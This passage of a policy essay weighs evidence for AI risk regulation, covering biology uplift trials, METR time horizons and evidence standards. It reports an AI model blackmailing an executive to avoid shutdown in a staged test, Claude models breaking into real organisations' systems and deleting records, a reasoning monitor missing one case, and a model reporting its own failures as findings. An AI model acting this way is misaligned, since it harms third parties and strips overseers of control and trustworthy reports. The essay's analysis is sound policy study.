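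The history of feeds tests the proposal for researcher access better than it tests the others. Appel calls Meta's 2020 election project "helpful but imperfect", and wants future programmes to guarantee lasting access, enough staff and money, and permission to publish. Appel also supports legal protection for outside researchers. The Meta project supports the general idea, since it let academics study what 208 million US adults saw on Facebook, which outsiders could not have recorded by themselves. It also shows that access alone is not enough, because the academics could not use the raw data and Meta did not give them the details they requested about its emergency changes to the feed.

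Researchers who study chatbots have one advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues could connect participants to commercial models and choose their own questions without relying on the companies, which is why the attitude step already has good evidence. More access of that kind would add little compared with the companies' records of real conversations, from which researchers could learn how many people ask about candidates and what answers they get. Because those records are very private, researchers would need totals with personal details removed, or conversations that users agree to share.

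An access law written with the Meta project in mind would also require companies to keep a dated record of changes to their models and to the hidden instructions that shape the models' answers. Otherwise researchers could study a chatbot through an election season without knowing that the company had changed it partway through.

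## What evidence supports claims of catastrophic AI risk?

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, a risk is catastrophic if an AI model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers of the most capable models must publish how they assess and reduce such risks. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties on developers of models with systemic risk, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can comply. These rules aim to prevent harm on a scale that AI has not yet caused, so the evidence for them comes from experiments and much smaller incidents.

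The laws and AI companies' own rules rely on three claims: models help untrained people get closer to making biological weapons, models act against the intentions of their developers or users, and capabilities grow faster than the law can adapt.

### Help with biological weapons

California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving "expert-level assistance" with creating or releasing a biological weapon. The EU code also calls for developers to assess this danger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already had its own rule for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or use such a weapon. In May 2025, Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 could give this help, but it released the model under stricter protections because it could not rule that out.

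The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. Measuring it requires a comparison group, because someone who succeeds with a model might have succeeded with a search engine. Researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure, because a person may be able to answer questions about biology but not do the laboratory work, or do the laboratory work but not carry out an attack.

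By 2025, the leading AI models outperformed experts on question-based tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. Trials with novices at a computer, such as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), use similar material, including multiple-choice questions, written answers and coding. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) None of these tasks requires manual skill or practised observation.

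*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI models help novices do laboratory work in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group they came from.

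Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This null result rules out very little. If the true figure were 2.62, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The trial was imprecise because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

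Other measures favoured the AI group. In a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Most likely, the models helped a little and the trial was too small to establish it.

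Critics of the biological weapons claim can point out that exam results poorly predicted how useful the models would be, since models that outscored experts did not measurably help beginners finish the work. The groups with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

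Defenders can reply that the trial tested old models with inexperienced users. The participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Practised users might have got more from the same models, although participants who used AI more were not measurably better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. By the time they published it in February 2026, all three companies had released newer models. A later null result from a larger trial with current models and experienced users would be more reassuring.

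The trial also had some ties to industry. One of its funders, the Frontier Model Forum, was set up by AI companies and had a representative on the board that advised on the trial's design and authorised publication. But the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run, and the researchers collected their own data, so they were in a much stronger position than the academics who worked with Meta.

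Even the nine people who completed the central tasks had not shown that they could make a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and set the tasks separately, so nobody had to run a whole project. A real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and carry out the whole, unsimplified project without being discovered. No ethical experiment can test whether novices could do this, so any estimate of the risk has to rely partly on judgement.

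The size of the risk also depends on an attacker's chance of success without AI. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, a one-in-a-million chance would still be tiny, but a one-in-a-hundred chance would mean four more successes per thousand attempts, any of which could kill many people. The trial measured how well novices did at laboratory tasks, so it cannot show what an attacker's chance would be without AI. It also did not test trained biologists, who may gain more from AI because they are better at noticing its mistakes.

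### Acting against developers' and users' intentions

California's law counts a model that evades the control of its developer or user as a possible source of catastrophe, and the EU code lists loss of control among the risks to assess. California also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Legislators had good reason to exclude such tests, since much of the early evidence came from them.

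In a staged test, researchers put a model in an invented situation and record what it does. In one that Anthropic published in June 2025, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the figure is not an estimate of how often a model working as an office assistant would blackmail someone.

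In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise studies of "scheming", in which an AI model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, so their criticism comes from inside the field. They compare these studies with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and had no strong theory to test. One of their most famous subjects, a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, turned out to be largely copying his teachers' signs.

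In the blackmail test, the same threatening email could come from a model with a lasting goal of staying in operation or from a model continuing a story in the way such stories usually go. Counting the threats does not distinguish between the two. Researchers would need to predict how each kind of model would respond to a change in the situation, and then make that change. Summerfield and colleagues ask for more rigorous research and do not claim that scheming is impossible.

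Staged tests can also make models look safer than they are. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that models can usually tell a test from real use and behave better during tests. If METR is right, a staged test might provoke behaviour that would never occur in real use, or suppress behaviour that would. Unplanned events are therefore especially valuable as evidence.

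Several such events came to light in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four began as exercises in which a model had to find secret information on a fictional target's computer. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. As is usual in these exercises, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with the released versions.

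| Model | What it did | How it dealt with signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
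| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised it was not |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models had written that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Summerfield and colleagues had warned about a similar mistake, although in this case it made the model look better.

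To distinguish between possible explanations, Anthropic's researchers then restarted Claude Mythos 5 from particular points in the record, after editing the evidence in front of it. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed other copies of the model the same computer output without what had come before, and those copies were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

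From this and other evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they had been reckless about harm. The experiments support this for Mythos 5. If it had only been sincerely mistaken about the simulation, stronger evidence should have changed its actions more than it did. Still, "biased reasoning" is a term normally used for people, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the model's training.

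These incidents answer part of the criticism, because nobody scripted the break-ins and they damaged real companies. The evidence is also more than anecdotal, because Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases and found no others as severe. Nor can faulty set-up explain every such event. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

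In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were trying to complete the tasks people had set them. The company found no goals beyond those tasks, no coordination with other models and no attempt to hide what the models had done, so the incidents do not show scheming. An employee who breaks into the wrong building to get a file for a manager has done something dangerous, but has not betrayed the manager. The stronger claim, that models secretly pursue their own goals, needs different evidence.

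The incidents also do not show how often models behave recklessly in ordinary use. Dividing the seven runs involved by the 481 million records would not give a meaningful rate, because few of the other records would have offered the same opportunity. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. In a staged copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted only after stating that the scene was simulated, which this time was true. Their 30% rate therefore may not show how often they would act this way if they believed the situation was real, the same difficulty that affects other staged tests.

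Anthropic tested monitoring software that checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The software caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Other safeguards, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have stopped it. A rule that only required companies to read their models' reasoning could therefore miss cases where that reasoning is misleading.

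Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate, with access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic has also published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, which outsiders can check. California's reporting duty probably did not apply to the four incidents, since nobody was reported injured and Anthropic found no deception of its staff. If it did not apply, the public learned of the incidents because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

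### The pace of AI and the pace of law

Legislators have planned for rapid progress by providing for updates to their definitions. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and lets the European Commission change that threshold as the technology develops. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

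The best-known evidence of the pace of AI progress is METR's measure of time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mainly in software, and records how long they take. METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time people need, and the model usually finishes much faster.

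Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, which METR needed because the old set could not reliably measure anything above 16. If the horizon is H now, then after t months it will be

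H × 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

That is a tenfold increase in one year and about a hundredfold increase in two. The AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal to entry into force.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

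A doubling in time horizon is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with a tenfold longer horizon is not necessarily ten times as capable or dangerous.

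Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October 2026 round met 65% of the requirements on average. In a pilot experiment, one of them set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

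Kelly Hong (2026) published a further round of results in November, three days before METR's report. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard on any of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

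These results are compatible with METR's, partly because the two organisations mostly set different kinds of task. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check. Developers can train a model on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when success is a matter of judgement. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, and cautioned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

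METR saw the same contrast when it gave models more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, while Epoch's staff know their colleagues, their readers and what the organisation has already published. So a model could match a newcomer's day of work and still fall short of someone who has been there for years.

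The standards of success also differ. METR reports the length of task at which models succeed half the time, while Epoch asks whether it could use the work without correcting it. Suppose a report has to meet ten requirements, and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one independently. Its average score is 90%, but only 35% of its reports meet all ten requirements (0.9¹⁰). If the chance of meeting each requirement rises to 98%, the average score rises by 8 points, while the share of fully acceptable reports rises to 82%. Models can therefore look unfit to work alone until shortly before they are able to. Epoch has already dropped one task, making basic charts, from its tests because a model can now usually do it in one try.

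Naam, a technology writer, thinks charts like METR's have misled people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. The extrapolated length of the tasks a model could complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that the gap is growing.

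This objection is strong against using time horizons to forecast what AI will do at work, which METR itself warns against, but weaker against the claim that AI is improving quickly. OpenAI's figures show that in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Even if the tasks are shorter than the charts implied, a success rate that doubles in seven months is rising quickly compared with the pace of most legislation.

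Measuring the pace is also becoming harder. METR ran randomised experiments in which software developers did some of their work with AI and some without. In early 2025, AI slowed experienced developers down. A later study suggested that newer models sped them up, but METR no longer trusts the method, because some developers refused to take part or held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. The missing tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was.

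Companies hold the most important data, as they did with social media feeds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI, which could shorten the time lawmakers have to act. According to Newsroom America, AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR still had the right to state that material was missing and whether its findings depended on it. By contrast, readers of the first Meta papers did not learn about Facebook's emergency changes to its feed until later.

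None of these studies measures whether law can keep up, which is the second half of the claim. A threshold based on computing power may go out of date within a year or two, but a duty to report break-ins does not depend on how capable models are. The studies measure general skill at software and research, and dangerous abilities may not grow at the same rate. The laboratory trial also shows how far performance on a test can differ from performance with real materials.

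### Where each claim stands

The table separates what researchers have observed from what people conclude from it.

| Claim | Shown | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models help untrained people towards biological weapons | With mid-2025 models, 5.2% of novices completed the central laboratory tasks, against 6.6% without, and the interval is wide | Models give modest help with individual steps, and newer ones give more | Whether any such help would carry a novice through to a real attack |
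| Models act against their developers' or users' intentions | Claude models broke into real systems in seven runs while pursuing tasks that people had set | The same recklessness could do far more damage in a model with wider access | How often it occurs in ordinary use, and whether any model secretly pursues goals of its own |
| Capabilities grow faster than law can follow | Time horizons on mostly checkable software tasks double about every 3.6 months, but no model met Epoch's standard for its staff's work | Open-ended work will follow, and fixed legal thresholds will soon go out of date | Whether dangerous abilities grow at the same pace, and which kinds of rule can keep up |

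## How much evidence should a law wait for?

Several questions about AI risk may stay open for years, and doing nothing in the meantime is also a choice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on weak evidence may entrench a law that is ineffective or harmful, but if it waits for strong evidence, people may suffer harm that a law could have prevented. The report, which was advised by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, does not recommend a way out of the dilemma.

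Legislators faced the same dilemma over feeds. The senators who introduced the first filter bubble bill in late 2019 would have had to wait almost four years for the results of the Meta experiments. Those experiments found that a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation, but nobody could have known in 2019 whether waiting would be harmless.

### The case against waiting for proof

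In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation favours inaction. They think the existing evidence gives a biased picture of the risks, partly because companies choose what to publish. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes produced threats against users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure. A record of safe operation reveals little about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986.

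Casper and colleagues' main historical examples are tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, Fred Singer argued that the science of climate change was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". They print both remarks beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

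These examples show that companies can misuse a demand for evidence, but in all of them the feared harm turned out to be real. A fair list would include false alarms and doubtful cases such as feeds, where people had good reason to ask for better evidence. Another weakness of the tobacco comparison is that the industry was disputing evidence that existed, while much of the evidence on the gravest AI risks does not exist yet. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, agrees with most of the argument but notes that some leaders of AI companies publicise the dangers of their own technology. Hiscott adds that a cynical explanation is that this encourages regulators to rely on the companies for guidance.

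Casper and colleagues' proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their AI systems, while process rules govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, they argue, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce evidence. They list 15 goals:

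- Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks, and would protect whistleblowers.
- Developers would register their most advanced models and document the models' intended uses, computing power, security measures and shutdown procedures.
- Developers would assess the risks, have an independent body assess them too, and explain how they plan to reduce them.
- After release, developers would monitor how people use the models, report serious incidents and label AI-made content.
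- Authorities would see all the documents and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.

By their count, the EU fully met nine of these goals in February 2025 and partly met five more, while the United States fully met only one, by having a government institute.

Requiring documents matters because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help someone sue the company. If the law requires companies to record risks, keeping quiet about a danger becomes riskier for them than writing it down.

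They consider two objections. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work, which is persuasive for those companies but less so for a smaller firm that builds an advanced model. The second is that process rules lead to stricter ones. Hiscott answers that lawmakers would have to pass the stricter rules separately, and would have better evidence by then.

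A more serious objection is that information may change nothing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response. A company can also fill in every form and still release a dangerous model.

### The case for a high standard

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 colleagues take the position that Casper and colleagues criticise most closely. Bommasani's group wrote in a 2024 article that if policymakers "pursue highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should "meet a high evidentiary standard". In a fuller version of the argument, published the next year with some new co-authors, the group accepts that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty to delay laws, and says that governments should not stay idle while they wait for evidence.

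Bommasani's group points out that standards of evidence differ between fields. Health policy relies mainly on trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses theory and forecasts. AI policy has no settled way of grading evidence. The group wants governments to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. It recommends testing models before release, monitoring harm afterwards, disclosing more to the public and legally protecting researchers who study models in good faith. It also favours defences that would be useful even without AI, such as better checks by companies that sell the biological materials an attacker would need.

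Both sides therefore want testing, disclosure and reports of harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also calls for reporting by developers. The two sides disagree about restrictions. Bommasani's group wants strong evidence before a government imposes costly ones, while Casper and colleagues think that a lack of evidence can justify delay but isn't decisive.

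Casper and colleagues also call the 2024 article's aims unworkably vague. For example, it called for a classification of AI risks when a detailed one already existed. The article's later version is more specific. They further object that five of the 17 original authors, including a vice president at Meta, had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The later version lists several such ties. Readers had a right to know about them, but they do not show that the argument is wrong.

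Neither version specifies how high the standard should be, which is the harder problem. Researchers may never be able to measure marginal risk precisely for rare disasters. The laboratory trial of AI and biology included 153 people and lasted eight weeks, yet its results could not rule out that AI more than doubles a novice's chance of success. If lawmakers wait for a statistically significant result and the trials are small, they could wait indefinitely.

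### When research is slower than the product

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) argue that society needs to change how it studies technology. The University of Cambridge, where Orben works, describes the loop they want to break. Technology companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to academics, who lack money and data. Good evidence about causes then arrives late or not at all, so governments struggle to justify regulation, and the companies have even less reason to pay for research. A product can also change every week, so a study may be out of date before it is published.

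Orben and Matias propose a system of "minimum viable evidence". Panels of experts, members of the public or people affected by a product would decide how much evidence of harm is enough to start testing remedies. If a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests, the panel would require less evidence. They also want public registries where people could report harm, as they can report polluted rivers.

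This standard applies to testing a remedy, a much smaller commitment than passing a law. It would have suited feeds, since the Meta project tested a chronological feed in three months, and legislators could have asked for such a trial before choosing their remedy. The standard might also have given them more remedies to choose from, since Bak-Coleman and colleagues complain that disagreement about causes has left social media research with few concrete policy proposals.

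Requiring less evidence to regulate secretive companies gives them a reason to cooperate, but secrecy isn't evidence of harm, since a company may hide data because it is commercially valuable. Registries are also limited, because they have no comparison group. If 10,000 people report that an app made them anxious, a researcher still has to find out how many would have been anxious without it.

### The case against extinction probabilities

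The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. People estimating the risk of extinction by AI have neither a past record nor a tested theory to work from. In a passage from their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), quoted by Casper and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". A figure such as 10% may therefore look precise, but it is somebody's judgement.

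Their argument is strongest against reasoning that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous harm. If one expert puts the probability at 1% and another at 0.001%, the expected harm differs by a factor of a thousand. No data can show who is right, so a legislator could justify almost any law by choosing the higher estimate.

But a government that refuses to estimate the probability still has to decide, and if it rejects a costly safety law, it has in effect judged the danger too small or too uncertain to justify the cost. Many AI laws also don't depend on a risk of extinction. California's definition of a catastrophe starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and researchers can study some of the steps that could lead to an event of that size.

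### A simple rule

A government could weigh these considerations with a rule of thumb. It should act if

probability of harm × size of harm × share prevented > cost of acting

The probability is the chance of the harm happening without the law. The share prevented is the part of the harm that the law would stop, which is the remedy step from the argument about feeds. The cost includes lost benefits and lost freedom as well as money. The government should then adjust for what it would learn by waiting, and for whether it could undo the harm, or repeal the law, if it turned out to be wrong.

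The numbers in this table are invented. They cover ten years in an imaginary country.

| Law | Probability | Size of harm | Share prevented | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed opt-out, to reduce polarisation | 30% | $20 billion | 0.1% | $6 million | $10 million |
| Mandatory reports of AI incidents | 5% | $100 billion | 1% | $50 million | $20 million |
| Licence for advanced AI models | 5% | $100 billion | 30% | $1.5 billion | $4 billion |

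Reducing polarisation would not by itself justify the feed opt-out law, even though the harm is quite likely in this example. The law prevents too little of it, because few people switch and leaving a ranked feed hardly changes their attitudes. But if five million people each value having the choice at $2, that adds $10 million in benefits and makes the law worth passing.

Requiring incident reports is worth the cost if somebody can act on them. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a collection of test cases for policy analysis, describes how a reporting law can fail when a developer reports a serious incident but leaves the harmful system running, and the authority has no power to stop it. If that lowered the share of harm prevented to 0.1%, the benefit would be only $5 million, less than the cost.

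The licence fails on these numbers, but it would pass if the probability were above about 13% ($4 billion ÷ ($100 billion × 0.3)). This break-even figure partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because legislators need to know only whether the probability is above or below 13%, not its exact value. But if informed opinion runs from 0.1% to 50%, even that question has no good answer yet.

In that case the government should consider what it could learn. Suppose the 5% comes from a one-in-five chance that advanced models are dangerous. If they are, an accident has a 25% chance of happening over the decade, spread evenly. Otherwise there is no danger. Suppose also that two years of incident reports would be enough to tell which is true. If the models proved dangerous, a licence for the remaining eight years would prevent $6 billion of expected harm and cost $3.2 billion, a gain of $2.8 billion.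 Since there is a one-in-five chance of this, being able to wait and decide then is worth $560 million today. Starting the licence immediately would cost $800 million over the first two years and prevent only $300 million of expected harm. The best plan is to require reports now and decide about the licence later. The reports would be worth their $20 million cost even if they never prevented an accident directly.

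But waiting would be a mistake if the harm were much larger and nobody could repair it. If an accident would do $1,000 billion of damage, the licence would prevent $3 billion of expected harm in those first two years and still cost $800 million.

The rule is useful mainly for showing what people disagree about, though it cannot give a government the true numbers. Two legislators who both think a serious accident is unlikely may still vote differently if only one of them thinks a licence would hold back useful medicines.

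### Which feed laws were defensible

Under this rule, a feed law could be worth passing even if its best-known justification was weak, as long as it had few downsides, lawmakers could repeal it and it had other benefits. The explanations and unprofiled feeds that the Digital Services Act requires meet these conditions. So does the switch in Thune's bill, although some users might see more posts from untrustworthy sources if they switched to a chronological feed. Privacy and choice were reasonable grounds for supporting either measure, and still are. Legislators who expected the switch to reduce polarisation were guessing, and the experiments have since made that guess look wrong.

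The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks is harder to judge. It could lead a platform to change what millions of people see, which would be seriously harmful if the platform chose badly. But because the duty applies only to risks that the platforms' own assessments identify, legislators didn't have to settle the polarisation question in advance.

New York's restriction on feeds for minors imposes more than a switch does, so it needs good evidence about sleep and compulsive use. China's requirement that algorithms promote "mainstream" values is the hardest to defend, because it affects what a whole country reads and because a policy's mistakes are hard to find or correct where people cannot freely criticise it.

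### A law that produces evidence

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is the part of feed regulation closest to Casper and colleagues' proposals. It lets approved researchers ask a national regulator to obtain internal data from very large platforms when the researchers need it to study systemic risks in the EU. It also requires the platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data. Lawmakers can justify this law without proof that feeds polarise people, as long as they have a good reason to investigate whether feeds do.

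So far, Article 40 has produced more disputes than findings about polarisation, and none of the major feed experiments relied on it. The detailed rules for internal data took effect in October 2025, three years after the EU adopted the law. That same month, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December 2025, it fined X, partly for similar obstruction.

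The law may still prove useful. Most platform data show only what people saw and did, so they have the same weakness as any comparison without random assignment. But the rules also let researchers request the results of companies' own tests of new features, which are often randomised experiments and so could reveal much more. Researchers still cannot make a platform run a new experiment.

If a law on access to AI companies' data also took three years to start working, the models it was meant to help people understand would be long out of date by then.

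### How AI differs from feeds

Some AI harms could not be undone. If Congress adopted a poor rule for feeds, it could repeal the rule, and feelings between the parties might recover. Nobody can reverse deaths from a biological weapon, and a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. This strengthens the case for acting before the evidence is complete, but only for risks of irreversible harm. Most errors a chatbot makes in office work can be corrected.

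Another difference is that developers can test many of a model's abilities before they release it, such as whether it can find security flaws or help novices in a laboratory. The effect of a feed on a whole society depends on how millions of people react to it and to one another, so no company could have measured that effect in advance. Governments therefore have a better chance of getting evidence about AI before the public is exposed to it.

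These tests are unreliable. Bengio and colleagues describe a gap between how models perform in tests and how they behave in use. In one study they cite, language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests were about the same as those of more reliable models. Good test results before release are useful evidence, but they cannot replace reports of how models behave afterwards.

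Models also improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Platforms change their feeds often too, but a new ranking formula rarely gives a feed a new ability. A study of last year's AI models can understate the current risk if newer models have gained dangerous skills, or overstate it if developers have fixed the faults it found. Laws that name a specific technique or test score will become outdated.

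### Rules that wait for a trigger

Conditional rules, often called if-then commitments in AI policy, are one way to plan for abilities that may never appear. They state in advance what a developer must do if a model shows a given ability. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, gives the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The developer would have to make sure that even a determined user could not get such advice from the model, and that terrorists were very unlikely to be able to steal it.

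Until a model reaches the trigger, the developer has to pay only for planning and testing, which keeps the cost of acting low while the probability of harm is uncertain. People who disagree about whether an ability will appear can still agree about what to do if it does. Bommasani's group also supports this approach.

Developers could make these commitments voluntarily, and 12 companies published or updated such plans in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. A law could instead require developers to write their own rules and follow them, or the government could write the rules itself. Transformer preferred requiring developers to write their own, because it expected companies under competitive pressure to break voluntary promises but thought too little was known to set the triggers in law.

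Whether evidence triggers a rule can depend on who has to prove what. Suppose a rule applies when AI at least doubles a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. The pooled estimate from the 2025 biology trial was that AI multiplied this chance by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This result would not trigger the rule if developers must act only once a trial shows a doubling, but it would if they must act unless a trial excludes one. Anthropic took the second, more cautious approach when it protected Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger.

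The cautious version will sometimes impose safeguards on harmless models, but it gives companies a reason to pay for large, precise trials, since only those can release them from the rule. Under the other version, companies benefit from running small trials that are unlikely to find anything. For irreversible harms, the cautious version seems better, at least where the safeguards are fairly cheap.

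### The bills before Congress

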